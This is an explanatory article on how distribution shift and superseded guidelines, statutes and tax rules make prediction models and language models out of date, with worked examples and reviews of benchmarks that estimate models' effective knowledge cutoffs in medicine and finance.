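# Distribution shift and stale training data in clinical medicine, finance and tax

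## What it means for a model to be out of date

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from past examples rather than following instructions written by a programmer. People often use a model for years after its training ends. This gap matters in medicine, banking and taxation because many correct answers depend on guidelines, statutes and supervisory rules, which the issuing bodies revise. A model whose training ended before a revision can keep giving the old answer.

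Both prediction models and language models can go out of date. A prediction model turns data about a patient or customer into a risk estimate or a score. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) presents one for hospitals that uses laboratory tests from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to estimate the risk of death after that. A common example in banking is the credit score, which estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay a loan. A language model takes text and produces text. A hospital doctor might ask one which drug to try first for a patient with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, and a bank employee might ask one how the tax office treats a customer's dividends. When a prediction model goes out of date, usually its scores no longer match what happens to patients and borrowers. An out-of-date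 language model typically produces fluent text containing a rule that no longer applies.

### Three ways the data can change

Statisticians write X for the inputs (a patient's age and test results, or an applicant's income and debts) and Y for the correct output (pneumonia or no pneumonia, default or repayment). The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of the two. It splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

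P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

Distribution shift means that P(X,Y), the joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y, differs between the training data and the data the model is used on. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y) is the frequency of each outcome. P(Y|X) is the probability of an outcome given the input, and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs given an outcome. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) classifies shifts by which of P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change and which stay the same.

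In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a change in patient demographics as a clinical example. A hospital may start to see older patients, while a given set of test results still carries the same risk as before. In finance, a lender might start to offer loans through a phone app and attract younger applicants, who repay as often as young applicants with the same finances always did. The model can still do badly if its training data included few people like the new patients or applicants.

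In label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of the patients have pneumonia. In January, the detector marks 5% of the week's patients as positive. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer, but it is much more common. Lipton, Wang and Smola suspect that the true rate is even higher than 5%, because a model trained on the August rate will tend to underestimate in doubtful cases. Card fraud can shift in the same way if a criminal group doubles the share of fraudulent payments and the new ones look like the earlier ones.

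Label shift damages calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk turns out to have the disease. To illustrate the damage with invented numbers, suppose 80% of people with pneumonia cough, and 10% of people without it do.

- In a quiet month, 10 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and 8 of them cough. So do 99 of the other 990. A cough therefore means a risk of 8 in 107, or about 7%.
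- In an outbreak, 50 of 1,000 have pneumonia and 40 of them cough, along with 95 of the other 950. The same cough now means a risk of 40 in 135, or about 30%.

A model from the quiet month would still estimate the risk at 7%. González and colleagues therefore note that calibration always refers to a particular sample, and that a model generally cannot be well calibrated both before and after a label shift.

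Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now has a different correct output. Dolin and colleagues list new medical guidelines as one clinical cause. For lending, *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a cause. For example, if a lender starts counting loans as defaulted when they are 60 days overdue instead of 90, some borrowers with unchanged payment records move from the non-default class to the default class.

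The three kinds of shift are less distinct than the formulas suggest. In the cough example, label shift also changed P(Y|X), since the same cough came to mean a higher risk. It differs from concept shift because pneumonia remained the same illness with the same signs. The three also rarely occur alone in practice, as Holzinger and Colletti (2026) point out in *Drift Happens*. For the intensive-care model, staff decide which tests to order, and their habits follow policy, insurance incentives and medical knowledge, so a new testing policy can change both the inputs and what a missing test implies about the patient. Terminology varies too. Many authors write "drift" for "shift", and label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift".

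### Why a rule change is an unusual concept shift

When a recession makes borrowers with a given income default more often, nobody has decided on the change or can name the day it began. The lender can estimate the new relationship between income and default only after those defaults occur.

When a rule is revised, by contrast, an authority publishes the new text and sets an effective date, the day from which it applies. For a clinical guideline this is usually the day of publication, but a statute often takes effect months later. The correct answer can reverse overnight even though the facts of the case stay the same. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026), a study of language models and German statutes, gives an example from tenancy law. A tenant receives notice on 10 February 2025 and objects by email ten days later. Until the end of 2024 such an objection needed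 a handwritten signature, and the landlord could have rejected the email. Since 1 January 2025 the law has required only "text form", which an email satisfies, so the objection is valid.

Rule changes are easier to handle than other concept shifts in that the new relation between input and output is written down, often before it applies, so nobody needs to collect a year of outcomes to discover it. They are harder to handle in that cases arriving after the effective date may look exactly like earlier ones, in which case statistical monitors that track only the inputs cannot detect the change. The developer's old data does not help either, because every example in it carries the old answer, and adding more of them reinforces the superseded rule.

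### The blood-pressure threshold of 2017

On 13 November 2017 the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology published a new guideline on high blood pressure. *High blood pressure redefined for first time in 14 years* (American College of Cardiology, 2017) presented it as the first comprehensive update since 2003. A blood-pressure reading gives the systolic pressure, when the heart beats, and the diastolic pressure, between beats, both in millimetres of mercury. Under the older definition, a person had hypertension if their systolic pressure averaged at least 140 or their diastolic pressure at least 90. The new guideline lowered these limits to 130 and 80.

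Suppose a developer trained a model on records from before the change to identify hypertension from blood pressure readings, and that, for simplicity, the model reproduces the old definition without error. Among 1,000 adults, 140 (an invented figure) fall between the two thresholds: at least one of their numbers reaches the new limit, but neither reaches the old one. The model marks all 140 as free of hypertension on both days, which is correct on 12 November and wrong on 13 November. Nobody's blood pressure has changed, so P(X) is the same on both days, but for people between the thresholds, the probability of hypertension given the reading has gone from 0 to 1.

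The invented figure is close to the real one. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2017) put the share of American adults with hypertension at 46% under the new definition, against 32% under the old. Among 1,000 people, the number who count as hypertensive therefore rises from 320 to 460. The model still finds 320 of them, so the share it detects falls from 100% to about 70%. Its calibration also worsens, because 140 (about 21%) of the 680 people to whom it assigns no chance of hypertension now have the condition.

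The harm depends on what the model's output is used for. The guideline committee recommended changes in diet and exercise, without drugs, for most of the newly classified people. *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline on Chinese adults* cites an estimate by Paul Muntner and colleagues that the share of American adults recommended medication rose by only 1.9 percentage points. After the same revision, a model that recommends drugs would therefore recommend them to about 19 too few people in 1,000, while the diagnostic model misses 140.

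The 2017 guideline is now itself a superseded rule, meaning a guideline, law or standard that a later version has replaced. Its successor appeared on 14 August 2025. The American College of Cardiology's *New High Blood Pressure Guideline Emphasizes Prevention, Early Treatment* (2025) reports that the blood-pressure criteria remain the same, so a system that relies on the 2017 text would still give the right threshold, but it would get other points wrong. For example, the albumin-to-creatinine ratio, a urine test for kidney damage, was optional in 2017 and is now recommended for every patient with high blood pressure. It is therefore better to ask whether a particular recommendation is out of date than whether a whole document is.

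Whether a model is out of date also depends on where it is used. *Shifting Thresholds*, a comparison of the American guidelines, notes that the European Society of Cardiology (in 2024) and the European Society of Hypertension (in 2023) define hypertension at 140/90. The model in the example is out of date in Chicago, but its threshold matches the current European one.

### Cutoffs, governing dates and stale answers

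A language model learns rules from its training text, and what it has learned stays fixed once training ends. The stated cutoff is the date at which the developer says the training data end. The effective cutoff, the date up to which the model's answers show knowledge of a given subject, can differ. The model cannot have learned a rule adopted after the training data end, so someone has to supply the text. The usual method is retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents or the web when a user asks a question, then gives the model the question and the passages it finds. The operator can then keep the system current by updating the collection, without retraining the model.

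The current version of a rule may not be the correct one for a given case. Each case has a governing date, which determines which version applies, and finding the right answer requires comparing that date with the rule's effective date. In another example from Prior and colleagues, the governing date is the earlier of the two. On 3 March 2017, a German police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. Since 24 August 2017, the police have been allowed to do this for certain traffic offences, including drink-driving. In March, they could do it only if delay would have endangered the evidence. The order was therefore unlawful, and that is still the right answer today, even though the current statute would allow it.

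Finding the governing date can itself take legal work. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese dispute over a guarantee that the parties set up in 2016, with a new statutory framework in 2021 and a judgment in 2023. Under the general principle of non-retroactivity, the law in force at the time of the relevant events applies, so the law of 2016 would normally govern. There are exceptions, for example where the newer law fills a gap in the older one or protects the parties better. In income tax, the governing date usually comes from the tax year, regardless of when the taxpayer files the return. A doctor who treats a patient today nearly always wants today's guideline, but an auditor reviewing care from 2016 needs the guideline in force then, when a reading of 134/84 did not count as hypertension under the American definition.

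An answer can go wrong in either direction:

| | Older rule governs the case | Newer rule governs the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer applies the older rule** | Correct | Stale answer |
| **Answer applies the newer rule** | Recency bias | Correct |

A stale answer applies a superseded rule to a case that the newer one governs. Recency bias applies the newer rule to a case that the older one governs. A rarer mistake, which the table leaves out, is to apply a published rule that is not yet in force. *LexKairos* (2026), a test of how language models handle time in law, covers both superseded statutes and those not yet in force. In one of its tasks, the model must decide whether a given version of a statute was in force on a given date.

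Instructing a model to use the newest rule would therefore remove errors that come from using outdated rules, but add errors in cases that older rules still govern. Recency bias is a large problem in at least one benchmark. Huang and colleagues tested nine language models on Chinese civil judgments, and all nine scored above 70% on cases under the newer law and below 25% on cases under the older law.

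An answer is stale only if it would have been right under the superseded rule. A model that calls a blood pressure of 150/95 normal is wrong under both American definitions, so its error is not due to staleness. Prior and colleagues build this requirement into their test questions. They take two successive versions of a provision, check that the two differ in substance (a deadline, an amount, a right), and then use a language model to write a case whose answer depends on which version applies.

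## How long a rule change takes to reach a language model

How often a language model gives stale answers depends partly on how fast the rules change. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) examined 17 US government clinical guidelines that were still in circulation. They surveyed members of the panels that had written the guidelines, searched for newer evidence, and judged whether each guideline was still valid. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers reached no conclusion on the last. They estimated that half of the guidelines were outdated after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6), and that by 3.6 years no more than 90% were still valid. The pace varied a lot by subject. According to the agency's summary of the project, *Current Validity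 of AHRQ Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2002), the guidelines on heart failure and unstable angina were among the seven that warranted withdrawal, while both guidelines on pressure ulcers were fit to keep.

Later studies give similar figures. Alderson, Alderson and Tan (2014) put the median lifespan of guidelines from NICE, which issues them for the National Health Service in England, at about 60 months. A Spanish project sampled 113 individual recommendations, rather than whole guidelines, from four guidelines of 2008 and 2009 on depression, childhood obesity, prostate cancer and stroke. *Efficiency of pragmatic search strategies to update clinical guidelines recommendations* reports that 25 of them (22%) potentially needed an update after four to five years. The researchers' search returned 39,136 references, of which only 69 mattered. Cancer recommendations may change faster. The review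 *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a project by Johnston and colleagues in which a single year's evidence changed recommendations in 6 of 20 cancer guidelines.

These studies measure when new evidence overtakes a recommendation, which can be years before the issuing body replaces the text. The Spanish project's protocol, *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations*, treats a recommendation's life as ending when the first key study that bears on it is published. *Updated recommendations* compared nine updated NICE guidelines with their predecessors and found a median of 7.2 years between versions. A model that repeats a guideline after the evidence has changed but before the text is replaced may be giving poor medical advice, but its answer is not stale, because no newer rule exists yet.

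The US National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the tax authority who reports to Congress, counted about 4,680 changes to the tax code from 2001 to 2012, or more than one a day. Because this is a count of amendments, it cannot be compared directly with a guideline's lifespan. Most of the amendments affect few people. Many amounts in the code also go out of date every year because the tax authority adjusts them for inflation. Supervisory rules can last much longer. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance on how banks should manage their models, and they did not replace it until 2026.

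### Four rule changes and the models in use at the time

A new language model is already months behind on the day of its release, because the developer needs time to train and test it. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) lists release dates and stated training cutoffs for several dozen models. The gap between the two was four months for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, ten months for the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a year for Meta's Llama 3.3. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a test of how far models' financial knowledge extends, gives more recent dates. The gap was about four months for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

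People then use the model for a year or more. The exposure period is the time during which people use a model that cannot be relied on to have learned a rule already in force:

exposure = replacement date − the later of (release date, effective date)

The four cases below use this formula. In three of them, the model is Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released on 15 October 2025. For these three, we assume the user switches to Claude Haiku 5.5 on the day of its release, 7 October 2026. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the cutoff for Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge, which the table uses, and July 2025 as the cutoff for its training data as a whole.

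| Rule change | In force from | Model and stated cutoff | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the main dollar LIBOR rates | 1 July 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, September 2021 | 383 days |
| End of the restricted programme for clozapine | 13 June 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 | 357 days |
| US tax act of 2025 | Signed 4 July 2025, applies to tax year 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 | 357 days |
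| Federal childhood vaccine schedule | 5 January 2026 | Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 | 275 days |

President Trump signed the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act" in July 2025, but several of its provisions apply to all of that tax year. The act raised the 2025 standard deduction for single filers to $15,750, from the $15,000 that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had announced in October 2024. A model whose knowledge ends in February 2025 may therefore have learned the official figure for 2025 before it changed. Americans filed their 2025 returns in early 2026, within the exposure period. CBS News' *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* cites an Adobe poll in which about 26% of people said they were using AI for those returns, up from 11% a year earlier.

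For decades, interest on loans and derivatives around the world was tied to LIBOR, an average of the rates at which large banks estimated they could borrow from one another. The main dollar rates ended after 30 June 2023, and the usual replacement in the United States is SOFR, a rate based on overnight loans secured by government bonds. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a stated training cutoff of September 2021. The period of exposure to the outdated rule ends on 18 July 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. But the British regulator had announced the end date in March 2021, so the timetable could already have been in GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data. To answer correctly in August 2023, the model would have needed to have learned the timetable and been told the current date.

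On 5 January 2026 the US government cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child from 17 to 11. It left some vaccinations, including those against influenza and rotavirus, for parents to decide on with a doctor. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept its broader recommendations and published its own schedule later that month. The two had already diverged in 2025, when the academy recommended COVID-19 vaccination for all children aged 6 to 23 months and the federal schedule no longer did. A model that lists influenza vaccine for every child is therefore out of date on the January federal schedule but correct on the academy's. The January changes led to lawsuits, and a court order suspending the schedule would shorten the exposure period because the older answer would become correct again.

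Clozapine, an antipsychotic, can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells. The boxed warning on its US label used to say that the drug was available only through a restricted programme, in which pharmacies checked that patients were having blood tests. The Food and Drug Administration removed the programme on 13 June 2025 but kept the warning about the blood disorder. A pharmacist who follows a model's outdated advice to enrol the patient could delay treatment.

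Exposure does not show that a model gave stale answers, since retrieval could have supplied the new rule. Pęzik and colleagues report one answer that may have been stale. They asked Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with a stated cutoff of December 2023, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The European Union had made that value its limit in February 2024. The model relied on higher American thresholds and expressed no uncertainty. Outdated training data may be only part of the reason for the error, since the model applied American rules where European ones were relevant.

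### Why a model may miss a rule published before its cutoff

A rule published before a model's stated cutoff may still be missing from the model's answers, although the table uses the cutoff as a sharp boundary. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across its training data. If nine in ten training passages about the 2025 standard deduction give $15,000 and one gives $15,750, the model will still tend to produce $15,000, the older figure.

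A new rule usually starts at a disadvantage because people have copied, summarised and cited the old version for years, and few of those pages carry an expiry date. Official sites also have to keep old material for people with old cases. Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor at American University, told CBS News that the IRS website must hold information that was true in 2020 as well as information that was true in 2025. A model trained on both can list deductions that no longer exist.

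Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed how strong this effect can be in *Dated Data*. They introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the source version that a model matches best. The public training data for RedPajama, one of the models they tested, include a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Yet over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the data are versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A Common Crawl collection made in 2023 contains many pages with text from as far back as 2016.

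Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many. Cheng and colleagues found pairs of documents that differed only in spacing or only in citation numbers. Another dataset, RefinedWeb, excluded everything from Wikipedia's own site but still contained copies of its pages from other sites.

Removing duplicates from training data can also make a model's knowledge less current. The Pile, an earlier public dataset, deliberately includes three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and models trained on it closely matched Wikipedia as of that month. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on a deduplicated version lost this close match and had an earlier effective cutoff, because deduplication had removed the extra copies of the newer text. A developer who wants a model to learn a new rule may therefore need to repeat the rule in the training data on purpose.

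### Estimating the effective cutoff from perplexity

The method of Cheng and colleagues relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), with p_i the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after seeing the ones before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p_i )

If the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If it gives every token one in five, the perplexity is 5. Models usually predict text better when they have seen it in training, particularly if they have seen it many times. The procedure is as follows:

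1. Collect dated versions of the same documents. The researchers took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and saved one version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. Compute the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
3. For each month, drop the highest and lowest 2.5% of the values and average the rest. This keeps a temporary oddity, such as a page that became a redirect for a month, from distorting the result.
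4. Rescale each model's monthly averages to run from 0 to 1, since raw perplexities are not comparable between unrelated models.
5. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff for that source.

To check the results, the researchers searched the training data for text resembling the same articles and matched each piece they found to the closest monthly version. The months with the most copies generally had the lowest perplexity. For RedPajama, perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019, about four years older than its newest Wikipedia copy.

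Cheng and colleagues also ran the test on *New York Times* articles, with 500 from each month, and the effective cutoffs matched the stated ones. A newspaper adds new articles without revising old ones, so an article from 2020 has no earlier version that a model could learn from instead. Statutes and guidelines are more like Wikipedia pages, since each new version resembles the one it replaces. The researchers illustrate the risk with a hypothetical person who asks for tax advice from a model whose stated cutoff is 2023 but whose effective cutoff for the tax code is 2022.

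The method gave consistent results with as few as 100 documents, so it could work on a collection of guidelines if dated versions exist. But it requires the probabilities a model assigns to text, which many commercial services do not provide. The minimum in perplexity can also be broad, and the result is then better read as a range of dates. Low perplexity on last year's wording also does not show which rule the model would apply to a case. The models tested are now old, and developers may have since changed how they select and repeat training data.

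### Estimating it from dated questions

Questions about dated events can test any model that returns text. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 candidate questions from news articles of 2021 to 2025. They checked the candidates by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven a week, on events that nobody could have predicted reliably. A typical question asks for the date of an actor's death. The model that drafted the questions also scored each answer from 0 (no overlap with the reference answer) to 2 (full agreement). The researchers sorted the scores by event date and applied an algorithm that looks for sudden changes in the average. It weighs how well a constant level fits each stretch of scores against a penalty for every extra break, so it can find several breaks in one model's scores.

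The average for xAI's Grok-4 stayed at about 1.7 until its stated cutoff of November 2024, then fell. Claude Sonnet 4's average had two breaks, dropping from 1.25 to 0.93 after February 2023 and to 0.05 after December 2024. Its stated cutoff of January 2025 matches the second break, but its knowledge is already weaker for almost two years before that. The only break for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came in September 2023, although its stated cutoff is July 2024.

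Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early breaks may reflect separate stages of training. That explanation is uncertain because, in their table, a dozen models from nine developers all have their first break in February 2023. The developers may share web sources that contain less material from that point on, or the questions may become harder. The later breaks, where scores fall close to zero, are easier to interpret.

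Asking the model for its cutoff is much less reliable. Grok-4 gave a date in late 2023, about a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021. Models also differ in how often they decline to answer questions about later events. After its last break, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions, and gpt-oss-120b declined 32%.

#### FinCutBench

Li and colleagues built a similar test for finance to help people who test trading strategies on past data. If a model has already learned what happened to a share price in March, its "forecast" for March is not evidence that the strategy works. The test also shows when a model's financial knowledge ends. It has 9,000 multiple-choice questions, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about Chinese markets and half are in English about American ones. The questions are divided equally among economic conditions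 and policy, industries and supply chains, market movements, and movements of single assets. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The model answers every question three times, without documents or web access.

The researchers estimate a boundary date in four steps:

1. They compute the model's accuracy for each month, normally from a year before its release up to the release month.
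2. They test whether accuracy declines at all, by comparing earlier with later months at every possible dividing point. Corrections for the many comparisons keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%.
3. They fit a line with a high level, a straight decline and a low level. The boundary is the first month at the low level. If requiring a longer low stretch moves the start or end of the decline by more than one month, they add six earlier months and try again.
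4. They repeat the whole procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions, to see how much the date depends on which questions they happened to ask.

The table gives the results for six of the ten main models. The last column is the range that contains the middle 90% of the resampled dates.

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Boundary | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
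| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | None found | April 2025 | February to July 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |

None of the five stated cutoffs is later than the measured boundary, which looks much better than the results for RedPajama or gpt-oss-120b. But the boundary marks the end of a decline in the model's knowledge that can start long before. Haiku 5.5's knowledge begins to decline in October 2025, eight months before its boundary. The medical test TempoMed-Bench also found a gradual decline. The January 2026 vaccine schedule falls within Haiku 5.5's period of decline, so moving to that model might not end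 the exposure calculated above.

Accuracy before the decline can also be low. Haiku 4.5 scored 37.0% on questions about January 2025, the last month before its decline, which is 12 points above guessing. Most models' knowledge of economic conditions and policy extends at least as late as their knowledge of the other subjects, perhaps because more people write about an interest-rate decision than about one company's share price. This is mildly encouraging for rule changes, although recalling that an authority announced a decision is easier than applying the new rule to a case.

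Accuracy could fall in later months simply because the questions were harder, so Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, released before any of the events in this comparison. The Qwen2.5 models' accuracy fell by 3 to 5 percentage points between the first and last four months of each period, compared with 46.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 50.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell by 10.1 points, so question difficulty could account for a larger share of its decline.

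In a separate test, the boundary also predicted how well models could recall the reported earnings per share of 50 American companies. Sol was right for 87% of the results published before its decline began and 31% of those published after its boundary. On average over four models, performance at ranking American assets by expected return also fell by a statistically significant amount across the boundary. Performance on Chinese assets did not fall significantly, nor did the accuracy of genuine earnings forecasts relative to an older model. The dates are therefore most useful for judging what a model can recall.

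Li and colleagues also let models answer "I don't know" to questions about January to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra did so 96.4% of the time and got 98.4% of the remaining questions right, although it had picked the correct option 53.8% of the time when forced to choose. GPT-5.6 Terra said it didn't know only 63.7% of the time, and nearly half of its other answers were wrong. Giving models this option therefore works much better with some than with others.

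### Uneven knowledge before the cutoff

A model's accuracy can vary widely between years before its training cutoff. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models 197,011 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 American listed companies between 1980 and 2022, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 10% of the true figure. Llama-3-70B gave the correct 2017 revenue for 54% of companies but the correct 1995 revenue for only 6%, although company filings have been freely available online since 1995.

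All four models that answered the full set also did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020. The researchers do not explain why. Two of the four, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, have stated cutoffs in October 2023, so most of the figures were public before then. One plausible explanation is that reports, articles and databases keep adding text about a given year for several years afterwards. If so, training data collected just after a new rule is published would contain less text about it than data collected later.

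Accuracy also varied with company size. For Llama-3-70B, a tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. Models are probably more accurate about tax or drug-label changes that millions of people discuss than about those that affect a few hundred firms or patients, because widely discussed changes leave more text. This is an extrapolation, since Shah and colleagues did not test rules.

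Models also gave more wrong figures for larger companies. The regression results suggest that when Llama-3-70B failed to give the correct revenue, a tenfold increase in market value raised the odds that it gave a wrong number rather than none by about 20%. Models were also more likely to give wrong figures for the years where their knowledge was strongest. Users therefore cannot assume that a model will decline to answer when it lacks a fact about a familiar subject.

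## Out-of-date clinical recommendations from language models

A model's knowledge can become sparse well before its stated cutoff, so a doctor who asks about treatment may receive outdated advice without warning.

A language model may recommend a treatment that doctors have abandoned. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. Intensive control of blood sugar in critically ill patients looked beneficial until the NICE-SUGAR trial found that it increased deaths.

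The model may use an old threshold or definition. In 2022, the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity defined obesity in adults as a body mass index (BMI) of 25 or more. Its 2024 guideline also requires a measurement such as waist circumference to confirm excess fat.

The model may also apply old limits on who is eligible for a treatment. In 2021, a guideline from Spanish cancer societies reserved "watch and wait" (monitoring instead of surgery) for clinical trials and individually selected patients with rectal cancer. Under the 2025 version, doctors should present it as an option to anyone whose tumour has verifiably disappeared after initial treatment.

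Finally, the model may justify its answer with old evidence. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) asked Mistral 24B whether probiotics protect very premature babies from necrotising enterocolitis, a serious bowel disease. The model said they do and cited a 2014 review from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. A doctor who checked the citation would find a real review that supports the answer, but Cochrane's 2023 update called for more large trials before anyone bases policy on the evidence.

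Only the probiotics example is an answer from a model. The others are changes in guidance that could make a model's answer out of date. An answer can also mix old and new guidance. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found that models often recognise a revision without fully applying it.

### Choosing between the old and the new recommendation

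The most direct test offers a model both versions of a recommendation and records which one it picks. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this with TempoMed-Bench, which they present in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They built it in four steps:

1. They collected 23,195 possible guidelines from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical articles.
2. A language model picked out the real guidelines and linked each one to earlier guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic. After corrections, this gave 3,411 series.
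3. Where the archive had the full text of both versions, a language model extracted recommendations that had changed. A second model rejected pairs that concerned different diseases, patients or decisions, which left 721 changes.
4. A language model wrote a multiple-choice question about each change. The options are the current recommendation, the superseded one, two other wrong answers and "I do not know".

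Each question describes a clinical situation and names the guideline and its year. In one, a 45-year-old Korean woman has a BMI of 24.2, a large waist, fatty liver and a blood test in the diabetic range. She is obese under the 2024 guideline but not the 2022 one.

The table shows how three of the 14 models answered. The researchers asked each question in three versions to reduce the effect of option order.

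| Model | Current | Superseded | Other wrong option | "I do not know" | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9% | 25.3% | 14.0% | 5.6% | 0.2% |

GPT-4o gave the fewest stale answers, but mainly because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions.

Guan and colleagues found that when models answered incorrectly, they chose the superseded option more often than chance would predict. Random guessing among the three wrong options would select it a third of the time. It made up 55% to 64% of the wrong answers from models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 71% to 74% for models with 14 to 27 billion, and 82% to 85% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. More capable models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors matched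 the old guideline.

Some of this pattern may come from how the questions are written. One wrong option for the Korean patient is to diagnose obesity from her waist alone. A model that had learned neither guideline could rule that out and then guess between the two real recommendations. Other questions give away the answer. In one about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the hospital plans to have software fill in treatment details and raise alerts, and only the correct option mentions both. The 70.7% for GPT-5 may therefore overstate how many of the current guidelines it has learned.

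### Changed verdicts in research reviews

Vladika and colleagues tested knowledge of medical evidence rather than of guidelines. Cochrane updates many of its reviews as new trials appear, and sometimes the conclusion changes. To build a dataset called MedRevQA, the researchers collected the summaries of all 16,501 reviews from 2000 to January 2024 and had GPT-4o mini turn each one into a question and a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information). In a check of 100 examples, 95% of the questions and 92% of the verdicts were correct.

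Later reviews had reached a different verdict on 512 questions, which form a second dataset, MedChangeQA. The researchers checked every verdict in this dataset by hand. They then asked eight models for a verdict on each question and scored the answers against both the latest verdict and the one it replaced. A higher score against the older verdicts suggests that a model relies on older evidence.

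The score is F1, averaged over the three verdicts. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that verdict with the share of that verdict's true cases that it finds. Six of the eight models scored higher on the older verdicts, by 0.2 to 4.8 points. The other two scored higher on the newer ones, Llama 3.3 by 7.4 points and OLMo 2 by 2.9.

Vladika and colleagues conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge, but their results support this only weakly. Random guessing would score about 33, and every model scored between 26 and 37 on both the older and the newer verdicts. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. The share of "not enough information" verdicts also falls from 46% in the older set to 31% in the newer one, so a model that rarely gives that verdict has an advantage on the newer set, whatever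 its training data contain.

One of their examples also shows how easily a study can count an ordinary error as an outdated answer. The question was whether people with sickle cell disease who live where malaria is common should routinely take drugs to prevent it. Cochrane found little evidence either way in 2006 and judged the drugs beneficial in 2019. Llama 3.3 answered that doctors do not recommend them. The researchers call this answer outdated, but it matches neither the 2006 review nor the 2019 one.

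### Why models do worse on newer guidance

The larger dataset, MedRevQA, gives clearer evidence that models are more accurate on older medicine. The average score of five models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. Guan and colleagues found a similar decline for guidelines. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the guidelines became more recent, without a sharp drop at each model's training cutoff.

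Both groups suggest that older findings, like older rules, are more common in training data. Vladika and colleagues checked this for OLMo 2, whose training data are public, by counting how often the title of each review appeared in the data. The average count fell almost steadily from the oldest reviews to the newest. Cheng and colleagues found a similar pattern for old copies of Wikipedia pages.

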